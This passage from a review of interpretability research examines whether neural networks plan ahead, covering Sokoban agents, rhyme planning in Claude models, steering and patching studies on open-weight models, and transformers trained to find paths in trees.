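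The later analysis of the kernels supports a middle position. The network builds alternative routes at the same time and chooses between them by comparing the strength of arrows on a shared square. The result depends mainly on which route has connected without hitting an obstacle, which is a much cruder evaluation than a chess engine's estimate of who is winning. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

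### How much depends on this agent and this game

The Sokoban results fill the largest gap in the chess evidence by showing how a network constructs a plan as well as where it stores one. They also make it less likely that the agent relies on a large collection of memorized patterns, because the same few kernels extend routes on every part of the board and still work on boards larger than any in training.

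But the agent and the game make planning unusually easy to learn and study. The agent's memory matches the board square by square, and its kernels connect neighboring squares, which suits a game where each push moves a box to a neighboring square. The agent trained on 900,000 levels of a single game with fixed rules. In chess, a bishop or rook can affect distant squares at once, and there is no single target to work backward from.

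Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other separately trained networks of the same design, and most of these networks also had the competition between directions.

Planning of this kind also does not seem to need several ticks per move. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with nine layers and one tick per move, and it also represented future pushes and benefited from thinking steps. They found preliminary signs of planning even in a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps improved until about the sixteenth, as if the network worked out the boxes' routes first. But this network also processes the board as a grid, so the result does not show that a network without a built-in map would learn to plan the same way.

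## Planned rhymes in Claude

A Sokoban agent plans its route on a board, so researchers know which squares to read, but a language model has no board, and most text doesn't require it to reach a particular later word. In a rhyming couplet, however, the second line must make sense and rhyme with the first, so a model that chooses the last word early can build the rest of the line around it.

Lindsey and colleagues studied couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing "rabbit" only at the end. One group of features would make words that rhyme with "grab it" more likely, another would do the same for words that suit the topic, and the model would choose "rabbit" because it fit both. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary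 for general readers, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. This makes it less likely that they found planning because they were looking for it.

### From a rhyme sound to two candidate words

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku, choosing its most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers built an attribution graph for "rabbit", and the main path through it runs through the line break:

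1. Features active on the word "it" activate features for the rhyme sound, which the researchers labeled "eet/it/et".
2. At the line break, the sound features activate features for whole words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Six tokens later, when the model has written "starving", the "rabbit" features at the line break activate "say rabbit" features, which make that word more likely.

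Other features in the full graph make words with the "ab" sound in "grab" more likely, so both candidates rhyme with the whole phrase "grab it", not just its last syllable.

The word features are not specialized for planning. For example, a "green" feature found in another poem responds to "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled. Such a feature looks like part of a plan because it is active at the line break, several words before the word it represents.

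### Changing the word at the line break

The researchers tested this path by intervening on Haiku itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, or injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected how likely the model was to produce different last words.

They then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

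This test is good evidence that the line break holds the information about "rabbit" and "habit", but weaker evidence that other positions could not influence the ending. The two features are active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere leaves the original candidates in place, and the injected "green" has to compete with them. The test also covers only one couplet. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how often the pattern appears across poems.

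### The words that lead up to the rhyme

To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features made "like" more probable by activating a group of features that respond just before phrases such as "like a". A sentence about a man's hunger has no obvious place for a rabbit without a comparison.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line as well as its ending. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison because "habit" can describe hunger directly. The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times under each intervention to estimate how often different last words appeared, and the structure of the line changed to suit the new ending.

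They then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received each word once, as in the published examples, that is 35 of 50 lines. Four of the poems show what the successes look like:

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
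|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
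| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

None of these lines rhymes with the one before it, so the injected word overrode the requirement to rhyme. Some lines prepare well for their endings, with a meadow leading naturally to "green" and hopping pages to "rabbit", but "helpful and" in the last poem does nothing to prepare for "green". The model can reach an injected word without building a line that suits it, and the 70% figure does not distinguish the two cases. The figure may also include close synonyms, since the line ending in "hare" is among the successes.

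The figure measures how reliably Haiku follows a word that researchers place at the line break, not how often the model puts a word there on its own.

### How much the study covers

The researchers report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their tools may have missed the features in the other poems. The results don't show which explanation is correct, so half is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often Haiku plans.

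The graphs could easily have missed something, because they come from a replacement model in which 30 million transcoder features only approximate Haiku's MLP blocks. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the couplet as an existence proof, meaning it shows that the mechanism can occur.

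Errors in the replacement model matter less for the experiments on the last word, because the researchers ran those on Haiku itself. They also labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which left less room to fit their interpretation to the results. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests the same claims on open models, points out that the researchers did not report a numerical steering strength. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the injected "green" was about as strong as a plan the model would form itself or many times stronger.

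Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) fairly describes the evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. The examples are detailed enough to make planning in the carrot couplet quite likely, but they reveal little about how common planning is.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

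In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the carrot couplet again on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The description of the activation at the line break had five short paragraphs, all mentioning a rabbit. One gave "a greedy rabbit" as a possible ending for the verse. The description also included the word "habit".

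The description also contained inventions, including the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this phrase to illustrate how the method can go wrong. The repeated references to a rabbit are more trustworthy, but the verbalizer might have worked out the rhyme itself.

The researchers therefore edited the description to test whether this changed the model's output. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", then steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. They steered only at the line break, in the one layer that the autoencoder describes. When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, no lines ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the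 most common last words, appearing about equally often. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering succeeded only about half the time. Under what is probably a looser criterion, fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text partly broke down. One completion ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat", and another added a note in brackets that the line was meant to be humorous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failures:

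- The plan may have most of its effect in a different layer from the one they steered.
- The plan may be spread over several tokens, so that changing the line break alone leaves part of it in place.
- The reconstructor may not have reproduced the plan accurately.

A second experiment bears on these explanations. Instead of adding a difference, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the vector reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original length:

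new h = ‖h‖ × AR(edited description) / ‖AR(edited description)‖

Here AR(edited description) is the reconstructed vector. Replacing the whole activation is a harsher test than steering. Steering subtracts one reconstruction from the other, which cancels the errors they share, whereas replacement keeps those errors and loses anything the description failed to capture.

Replacement did not change Opus 4.6's behavior, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used an autoencoder for the layer where the 2025 study had located the planning. So the method can work when it targets the right layer, which makes the first explanation more plausible for Opus 4.6. It does not rule out the other two, since the models and their autoencoders differ in other ways. The Haiku result also supports the original study, because changing the same position with a different method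 also changed the rhyme.

The evidence of planning is weaker for Opus 4.6 than for Haiku. The edit changed the rhyme words but also replaced "carrot" with "cheese", so some of the push toward "mouse" may have come from the topic. "Mouse" also fits after "His hunger was like a" just as well as "rabbit" does, so the successful line gives little information about whether the planned word shaped the words before it.

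Opus 4.6 may also have memorized the couplet. Its unedited second line was identical to Haiku's, which Anthropic had published in March 2025 and other researchers had quoted since. If the couplet was in Opus 4.6's training data, "rabbit" could have been active at the line break because the model was recalling the line rather than working out a rhyme. Testing a new couplet would have avoided this problem.

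### A stored sound or a planned word

The line break could matter even if Haiku doesn't plan a word. The model might store only a cue for the rhyme sound, write a sensible line about hunger, and choose a fitting word when the line is nearly finished. Ma and Rui warn that attention could even have copied that cue to the line break without the model using it later.

Some models do work roughly like this, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second line. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Google's small Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", apparently by improvising.

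The experiments on the intermediate words count against this reading for Haiku. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme, so a cue that held only their shared sound could not favor one over the other. Yet suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed "like a starving" to "a powerful". The line break must hold something more specific than a sound, and the model must use it before the end of the line. The "green" injections are consistent with this, since a cue for words that rhyme with "light" would not lead the model to "verdant green".

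Another objection is that the "rabbit" features only set a topic. The model would then tend to write about animals, hopping and bouncing, and would eventually use the word "rabbit" without arranging the line to reach it. This fits a few of the injected lines quite well. But a topic alone does not explain why the word so often comes at the very end of the line, or why the features promote "like", which has no special connection to rabbits but lets the sentence end with an animal.

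However, the evidence about "like" comes from one couplet, and the examples with injected words are mixed. Maar and colleagues propose a way to measure such preparation across many poems. They take the second line, remove its last word, and ask the model to complete it without showing it the first line. If the planned word shaped the line, the model should still often find a word with the right rhyme. "Upon the meadow's verdant" would probably pass a stricter version that requires the exact word, but "who tried to be helpful and" would probably fail. Lindsey and colleagues do not report a test like this for Haiku.

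Planning explains the results for the carrot couplet better than a stored sound does. Haiku may well have relied on a stored sound in the poems where the researchers found no features for planned words.

### Whether the model compares its options

Both "rabbit" and "habit" are present at the line break, which suggests that Haiku chooses between two endings instead of planning just one. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model considers multiple alternatives and appears to hold them in parallel. "Habit" does seem to be a usable alternative, because when "rabbit" is suppressed, the model writes a line that leads sensibly to "habit".

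For this to count as search, the model would also have to evaluate the line that each word would lead to. The features the researchers found represent single words, not lines that end in those words, and nothing in the published graphs corresponds to an estimate of how good either line would be.

A simpler explanation is that the rhyme sound activates every word that matches it, and the carrot and the hunger give extra support to "rabbit", which then has the most influence on the line. Language models do something similar whenever they predict a word: they score every word in their vocabulary and usually choose one with a high score. The results from Opus 4.6 would also fit this explanation, since the edited description contained both "mouse" and "house" and the model ended its lines with each about equally often.

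The Sokoban network comes closer to evaluating its options, since a wall farther along a route weakens the route's first arrow. Nobody has shown that the strength of Claude's "rabbit" feature at the line break depends on whether a good line can lead to that word. A test could use first lines with two natural rhymes, one of them hard to reach in a sensible sentence. If the model compares its options, the features for the awkward word should weaken before the second line begins. Otherwise, they should stay strong, and the model should sometimes start lines it cannot finish well.

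## Do other language models plan ahead?

The evidence for planned rhymes in Claude comes from a closed model, so several groups have looked for planning in open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They reached widely different conclusions. Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, while Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that relies on rhyme information held at the line break. The studies set different standards for what counts as planning, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

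### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word beyond the next. They studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model had to continue descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Most of the 458 professions and objects in the test take "a", so a model can do fairly well by always writing "a". To write "an" in the right places, it must take the noun into account before writing it.

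All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the 0.6B and 1.7B models still wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an", and the 14B model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time.

The smaller models failed even though they could find the answer. In a companion task, some animals leave and the model must finish a sentence that begins "Now there", for example with "is 1" or "are 3". Small models worked out the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so a model can produce the right later word and still fail to fit the earlier words to it.

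In the 14B model, the attribution graph for the accountant example has four main steps, all at the word "is":

1. The description activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. These activate features that make "accountant", or its first letters, more likely as an output.
3. The accountant features also activate features for saying "a" or "an", which here favor "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

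Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the features for the planned word. In examples that a model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero, which made "an" less likely where it was the right article. In examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely where it was correct, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting the same number of random features did not help. Neither intervention changed the "a" cases much, probably because models write "a" by default and don't need a plan to do so.

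The features for "accountant" promote "an" largely through the features for saying "an". When the researchers boosted the planned-word features but held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the vector for "an", so that boosting one directly raises the other. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of mechanism appears.

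The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of this mechanism. They had many planned-word features active when they wrote "an" correctly and far fewer when they failed. The 14B model had many in both cases.

The ability also varies by language. In Spanish, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few features for the planned noun. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. This produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better.

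### Couplets in the same models

Writing a rhyming line of verse requires planning further ahead, and the Qwen-3 models did much less of this. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to continue. The 14B model wrote an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% when the researchers also accepted words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

The larger models mostly retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second. Features that mark the approaching end of a line trigger this retrieval. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

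The researchers then tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features for a new sound at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases at best, which is fairly high given that they rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention. This result meets the condition for forward planning.

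Steering changed the words before the rhyme, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did. But in the researchers' test for preparation, described earlier, the models reached the new rhyme about as often from their original line as from the steered one. The new words were no better as preparation for the rhyme, so they did not meet the condition for backward planning.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active in the larger models slightly before they wrote it. When the researchers boosted such features in children's stories, the models sometimes built a phrase around the word, as in "She saw a cat in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

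In this family, planning improves with model size, but forward planning improves sooner than backward planning. The largest model that Hanna and Ameisen examined internally can prepare an article and occasionally a short phrase, but they found no good evidence that it prepares a whole line.

### Steering 23 models toward new rhymes

Maar and colleagues wanted tests that would work on many models without transcoders. They used 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most came in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

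To move a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they built a steering vector from 85 first lines with each ending:

v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

The researchers took both averages at the same layer and position, and added v there while the model processed a new first line. The position was either the last word of the line or the line break. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favored a second line ending in "every trick". With v added, it favored one ending in "sun and rain".

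They measure forward planning by how often the second line ends in the new rhyme. When steered at the last word, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. The clearest exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

Maar and colleagues tested backward planning with the method described earlier, in which a model completes the second line without seeing the first. All the models found a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the line favored that rhyme. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher, but they concluded that implicit planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

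This is good evidence that the line's earlier words are related to its ending, but the relation could come partly from the first line's subject. For instance, first lines ending in "night" or "light" may often be about darkness. A model that continues that subject will write words that suit "night", even if it has not chosen that ending. Steering controls for the subject because the first line stays the same, but the vector may carry meanings common among words with the new rhyme.

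In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced part of the mechanism. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, look back at both the last word of the first line and the line break. In the "brick" couplet, the model originally gave "sun" a score 2.6 below that of "every" at the point where the two versions of the line part ways. Steering put "sun" 5.48 ahead. When the researchers removed the steering and changed only the output of these two heads, "sun" was 4.61 ahead. The heads therefore account for:

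(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89% of the effect

The figures for three other couplets ranged from 59% to 93%. These heads attend to earlier text throughout the second line, but they usually influence the output only near the end of the line. This fits preparing the last few words better than planning the whole line.

Maar and colleagues also tried to steer toward a specific word instead of a sound. On one prompt, they shifted the share of lines ending in "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these models may therefore plan a rhyme but not a specific word, unlike Claude, which planned the word "rabbit".

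### Planned answers to questions

The same researchers steered models between pairs of answers, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", by intervening at the end of the question, before the answer began. In all 23 models, this made the new noun more common and shifted the choice between "a" and "an". When a question strongly suggested one answer, steering toward the other raised that noun to only part of its normal frequency.

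The article result agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's but is less precise, because a vector computed from questions that lead to "an elephant" could directly raise the probability of "an" as well as carry information about elephants. The model would then change its article even if the noun had no influence on that choice.

In a small test, Gemma 3 27B was asked how many keys remain when there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering toward "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question, however. Across the test, it produced the new number in at most 9% of cases.

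### A rhyme that moves to the line break

Ma and Rui asked where models store the rhyme while they write. They tested Qwen3 models up to 32B, Gemma-3 models up to 27B and Llama-3 models up to 70B. They first compared how well probes could read the upcoming rhyme word at different positions.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did better than probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the results were consistent with no advantage.

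The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. A successful patch made the model continue the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". With all layers patched at once, the largest models gave these results:

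| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself, even though a probe can read the rhyme at the line break.

Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break partway through its layers. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word had a strong influence in the early layers, but this dropped sharply around layer 30. The line break's influence rose at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where patching it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. After it, patching the last word has little effect on the rhyme.

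They traced most of the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Changing random sets of heads in the same way had no effect.

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only five pairs of lines. But the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large, and it reappeared when Ma and Rui used steering vectors on the three largest models. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

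Even Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues prevented later words from attending to the line break, because it could use the last word before the break instead. It failed only when they blocked attention to both.

### Planning in computer code

A program's early words often commit it to a particular method, so code might be a better place to find planning. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short programming problems and examined 60 that its instruction-tuned version solved. They labeled a feature as planning if it promoted a later token and suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between the two tokens, and removed the later token from the output.

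In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. The model wrote "sort(key=lambda x: x[1])". Features that promote "1" were active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket early and never specified how to sort.

Their method found planning in 13 problems and improvisation in 11. It was inconclusive on the other 36, so the results do not show how common planning is in code. The same model improvised on the carrot couplet that Claude had planned, which suggests a model may plan in one kind of text and not in another.

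The criteria may also be too easy to meet. If suppressing a feature makes the model write a different program, the later token will often disappear whether or not the feature represented a goal. In two of the three cases described in detail, the earliest planning feature was in the network's first layer. One such feature was active on the word "find" in the problem description and promoted the "2" in a formula that the model wrote much later. A first-layer feature results from very little computation, so it is more likely to be a useful association than a worked-out plan.

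### Longer stretches of text

Newer models also contain information about events well beyond the next phrase. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. The researchers marked 23,355 events and trained probes to predict whether later events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

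The probes predicted events better than the base rates did for at least four events ahead. But predictors trained only on the text so far did nearly as well or better, except for the next event. Most of what the probes detect about distant events may therefore follow from the story already written. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of Llama 3.2 3B, reports similarly modest lookahead at paragraph breaks, which it compares to seeing 5 to 10 tokens ahead.

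Jung and colleagues also steered two of their models toward events that change relationships. This worked in OLMo 3.1 32B at high strengths, with some loss of quality. It did not work in Gemma 4 31B, although the probes predicted the next event about as well in both models. Because they steered at every token, the OLMo result shows that the direction can influence a story as the model writes it, but not that the model had chosen an event in advance.

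### The results side by side

For tests in which the possible goal is a later word or answer, the table shows the three kinds of evidence separately. "Causes the last word" means that changing the representation changes the later rhyme, noun or code token.

| Study | Model | Task | Readable in advance | Causes the last word | Shapes the words between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | "A" or "an" | Yes, mainly from 4B | Often, when steered in other text | Yes, most reliably at 14B |
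| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Couplets | Rhyme sound | About 40% at best | No clear preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Couplets | Checked in two models | Yes, from the first line's last word | Yes, less in small models |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Questions | Not tested | Partly | Yes, the article changes |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | At the line break in the largest models | From the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
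| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Carrot couplet | Rhyme sound | Only just before the word | No |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Code | In 13 of 60 problems | In the same 13 | In the same 13 |

### Why the conclusions differ

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. Suppose a model doesn't use the rhyme word "fright", at the end of the first line, until it reaches the end of the second line and attends back to it. Changing the activations at "fright" will still change the model's rhyme, because it is almost the same as changing the input word. Maar and colleagues count this kind of result as forward planning. Ma and Rui treat it as ordinary conditioning on the rhyme word and look for a plan at the line break instead. Both papers found that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in nearly every model that can rhyme.

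The claim that all 23 models plan therefore depends mainly on the backward tests, which measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and test whether the words of the line that follows make the right rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and leave the steering on, then test whether a steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does. A line whose last two or three words suit the rhyme could easily pass the first test but make little difference in the second.

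The models themselves also differ. Ma and Rui used the same method throughout and found a large effect in Gemma-3-27B but almost none in Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone does not produce a plan at the line break. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. This does not fully explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them, and patching their line breaks had no effect.

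Steering strength affects the size of many results. *Planning or Improvisation?* tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and found that the best strength varied 25-fold between setups. In one setup, steering with one feature for a rhyme made the target word 3.5 times as likely, while a different feature for the same rhyme made it 33,860 times as likely, though its probability was still below 1%. The paper also criticizes Maar and colleagues for using a multiplier of 1.5 throughout, since the vectors it multiplies are about 29 times longer in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 1B. In the paper's own replication, steering halved the rate of rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B.

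This makes it risky to rank models by how well steering works. However, the replication steered at a fixed depth, while Maar and colleagues used the best layer and position for each pair of rhymes, which may also inflate their figures.

Patching avoids the problem because it has no strength setting to choose. *Planning or Improvisation?* replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weak steering is therefore not a good explanation for the missing effect at the line break in this model.

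How rhymes are scored matters less, though it can mislead. Accepting vowel-only rhymes raised Hanna and Ameisen's steering success from about 40% to as much as 60%. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, the number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 after steering at the line break, but this apparent gain became a loss once the researchers excluded lines that contained the injected word, "around". The model had usually just put that word at the start of the line, and some of those lines then ended in "around" or "found". Changes of this size can alter the conclusion about a small model, but they cannot explain the gap between 2% and 67% in Ma and Rui's patching results.

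There is good evidence that open models plan a word or two ahead, especially those with about 4 billion parameters or more. Gemma 3 27B is the best candidate for longer plans like Claude's. It uses rhyme information at the line break and writes lines that favor the rhyme, but there is still little evidence that it plans a specific word.

### Why training may discourage planning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model must represent the later word and also learn how to prepare for it, which differs by task. A model that learns to choose "an" before "accountant" does not thereby learn how to lead up to "night". Models may therefore learn simpler ways to predict text first, and small ones may have no capacity left for plans that rarely help.

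The usual training method may also reduce the benefit. During pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the correct token, whatever it predicted. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For the words "an accountant", the training loss is:

loss = −ln p("an") − ln p("accountant", given "an")

Suppose the model gives "an" a probability of 10%, and gives "accountant" 80% once it has seen "an". The two loss terms are about 2.30 and 0.22. The large loss on "an" gives the model some training pressure to predict the article. But the mistake does not make "accountant" any harder to predict, because the training text supplies "an" regardless. If the model were generating the text itself, it would probably write "a", and then it would have to either break the grammar or use a different noun.

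In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answer and receives a reward for the result, so an early word that leads to a poor ending can lower the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on models to plan.

The available comparisons do not settle how instruction tuning affects planning. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores after instruction tuning. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The base model sometimes planned toward a wrong token, and in one case suppressing that token's features led it to the correct formula. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists, but they had chosen only problems that the tuned model could solve, which gave that model an advantage. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, tuned models did better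 with "is" and "are", while base models did slightly better with "a" and "an".

Instruction tuning can include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, and none of these comparisons separates their effects. A more direct test would be to run the article and couplet tasks on copies of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning.

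## How many planning steps fit into one pass

Planning a rhyme takes only a few dependent steps, such as finding the rhyme sound and then a word that has it. The rhyme studies therefore provide little evidence about how many steps a model can plan before it has to write something down. Researchers measure that limit with path-finding puzzles, where they can set the number of steps exactly. In these puzzles, the limit depends on the model's number of layers, the method it has learned, and the examples it learned from.

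### A transformer that works back from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and worked out most of its method. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, then gives the goal, which lies at the end of a branch, and the root, where the path starts. The model must write the path one node per pass, so at every fork it has to determine which child leads to the goal before it writes the next node. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

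Here is a smaller tree, with root A and goal K:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H, F→J, J→K

The correct next node is C. A model that started from the root would have to follow the branches under both B and C. Starting from the goal is easier, because every node has only one parent. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent to the position of its child in the list, so the position for K also stores J. The head also copies the goal to the last position of the input, where the model makes its prediction. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node it found most recently:

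| Layer | Connection the head uses | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | K, the goal |
| 2 | J→K | J |
| 3 | F→J | F |
| 4 | C→F | C |
| 5 | A→C | A, the root |

The chain has now reached the start of the path, and the node it reached just before that, C, is the next step. After the model writes C, the next pass has one level fewer to climb. With six layers, the model can climb at most five levels this way, because the first layer only copies.

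Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant level above the goal. In the example, they could take layer 3's output from any tree where F is two levels above the goal. If the output encodes only which node is at that level, the swap should not lower performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

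For longer paths, the model joins several chains. Suppose the six-step path is A→C→F→J→K→M→N. By the fourth layer, the last position holds N, M, K and J. Meanwhile, positions that the model doesn't need for anything else, such as those of commas, have traced paths back from other nodes. If one started at J, it holds J, F, C and A. Both chains contain J, so the model can join them and find that C comes after A. When the researchers replaced the activations at these spare positions, which they call register tokens, the predictions did not change for paths of up to four steps. They changed slightly at five steps and substantially beyond that.

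The model also has a cruder fallback. Its last two layers raise the probability of any child of the current node that has children of its own. Long paths have fewer side branches, so this heuristic is often right.

The model's main method is lookahead, because it uses nodes farther along the path to choose the next one. It isn't search as defined earlier, because climbing from the goal never requires choosing between continuations. The analysis covers only one model and only inputs that list the connections from the leaves up to the root.

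### Doubling the distance with each layer

A transformer that joins chains can plan more steps than it has layers, because it isn't restricted to climbing one level per layer. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to find connections in graphs and found that a systematic version of this method explained almost all the models' answers. In this version, the position for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets.

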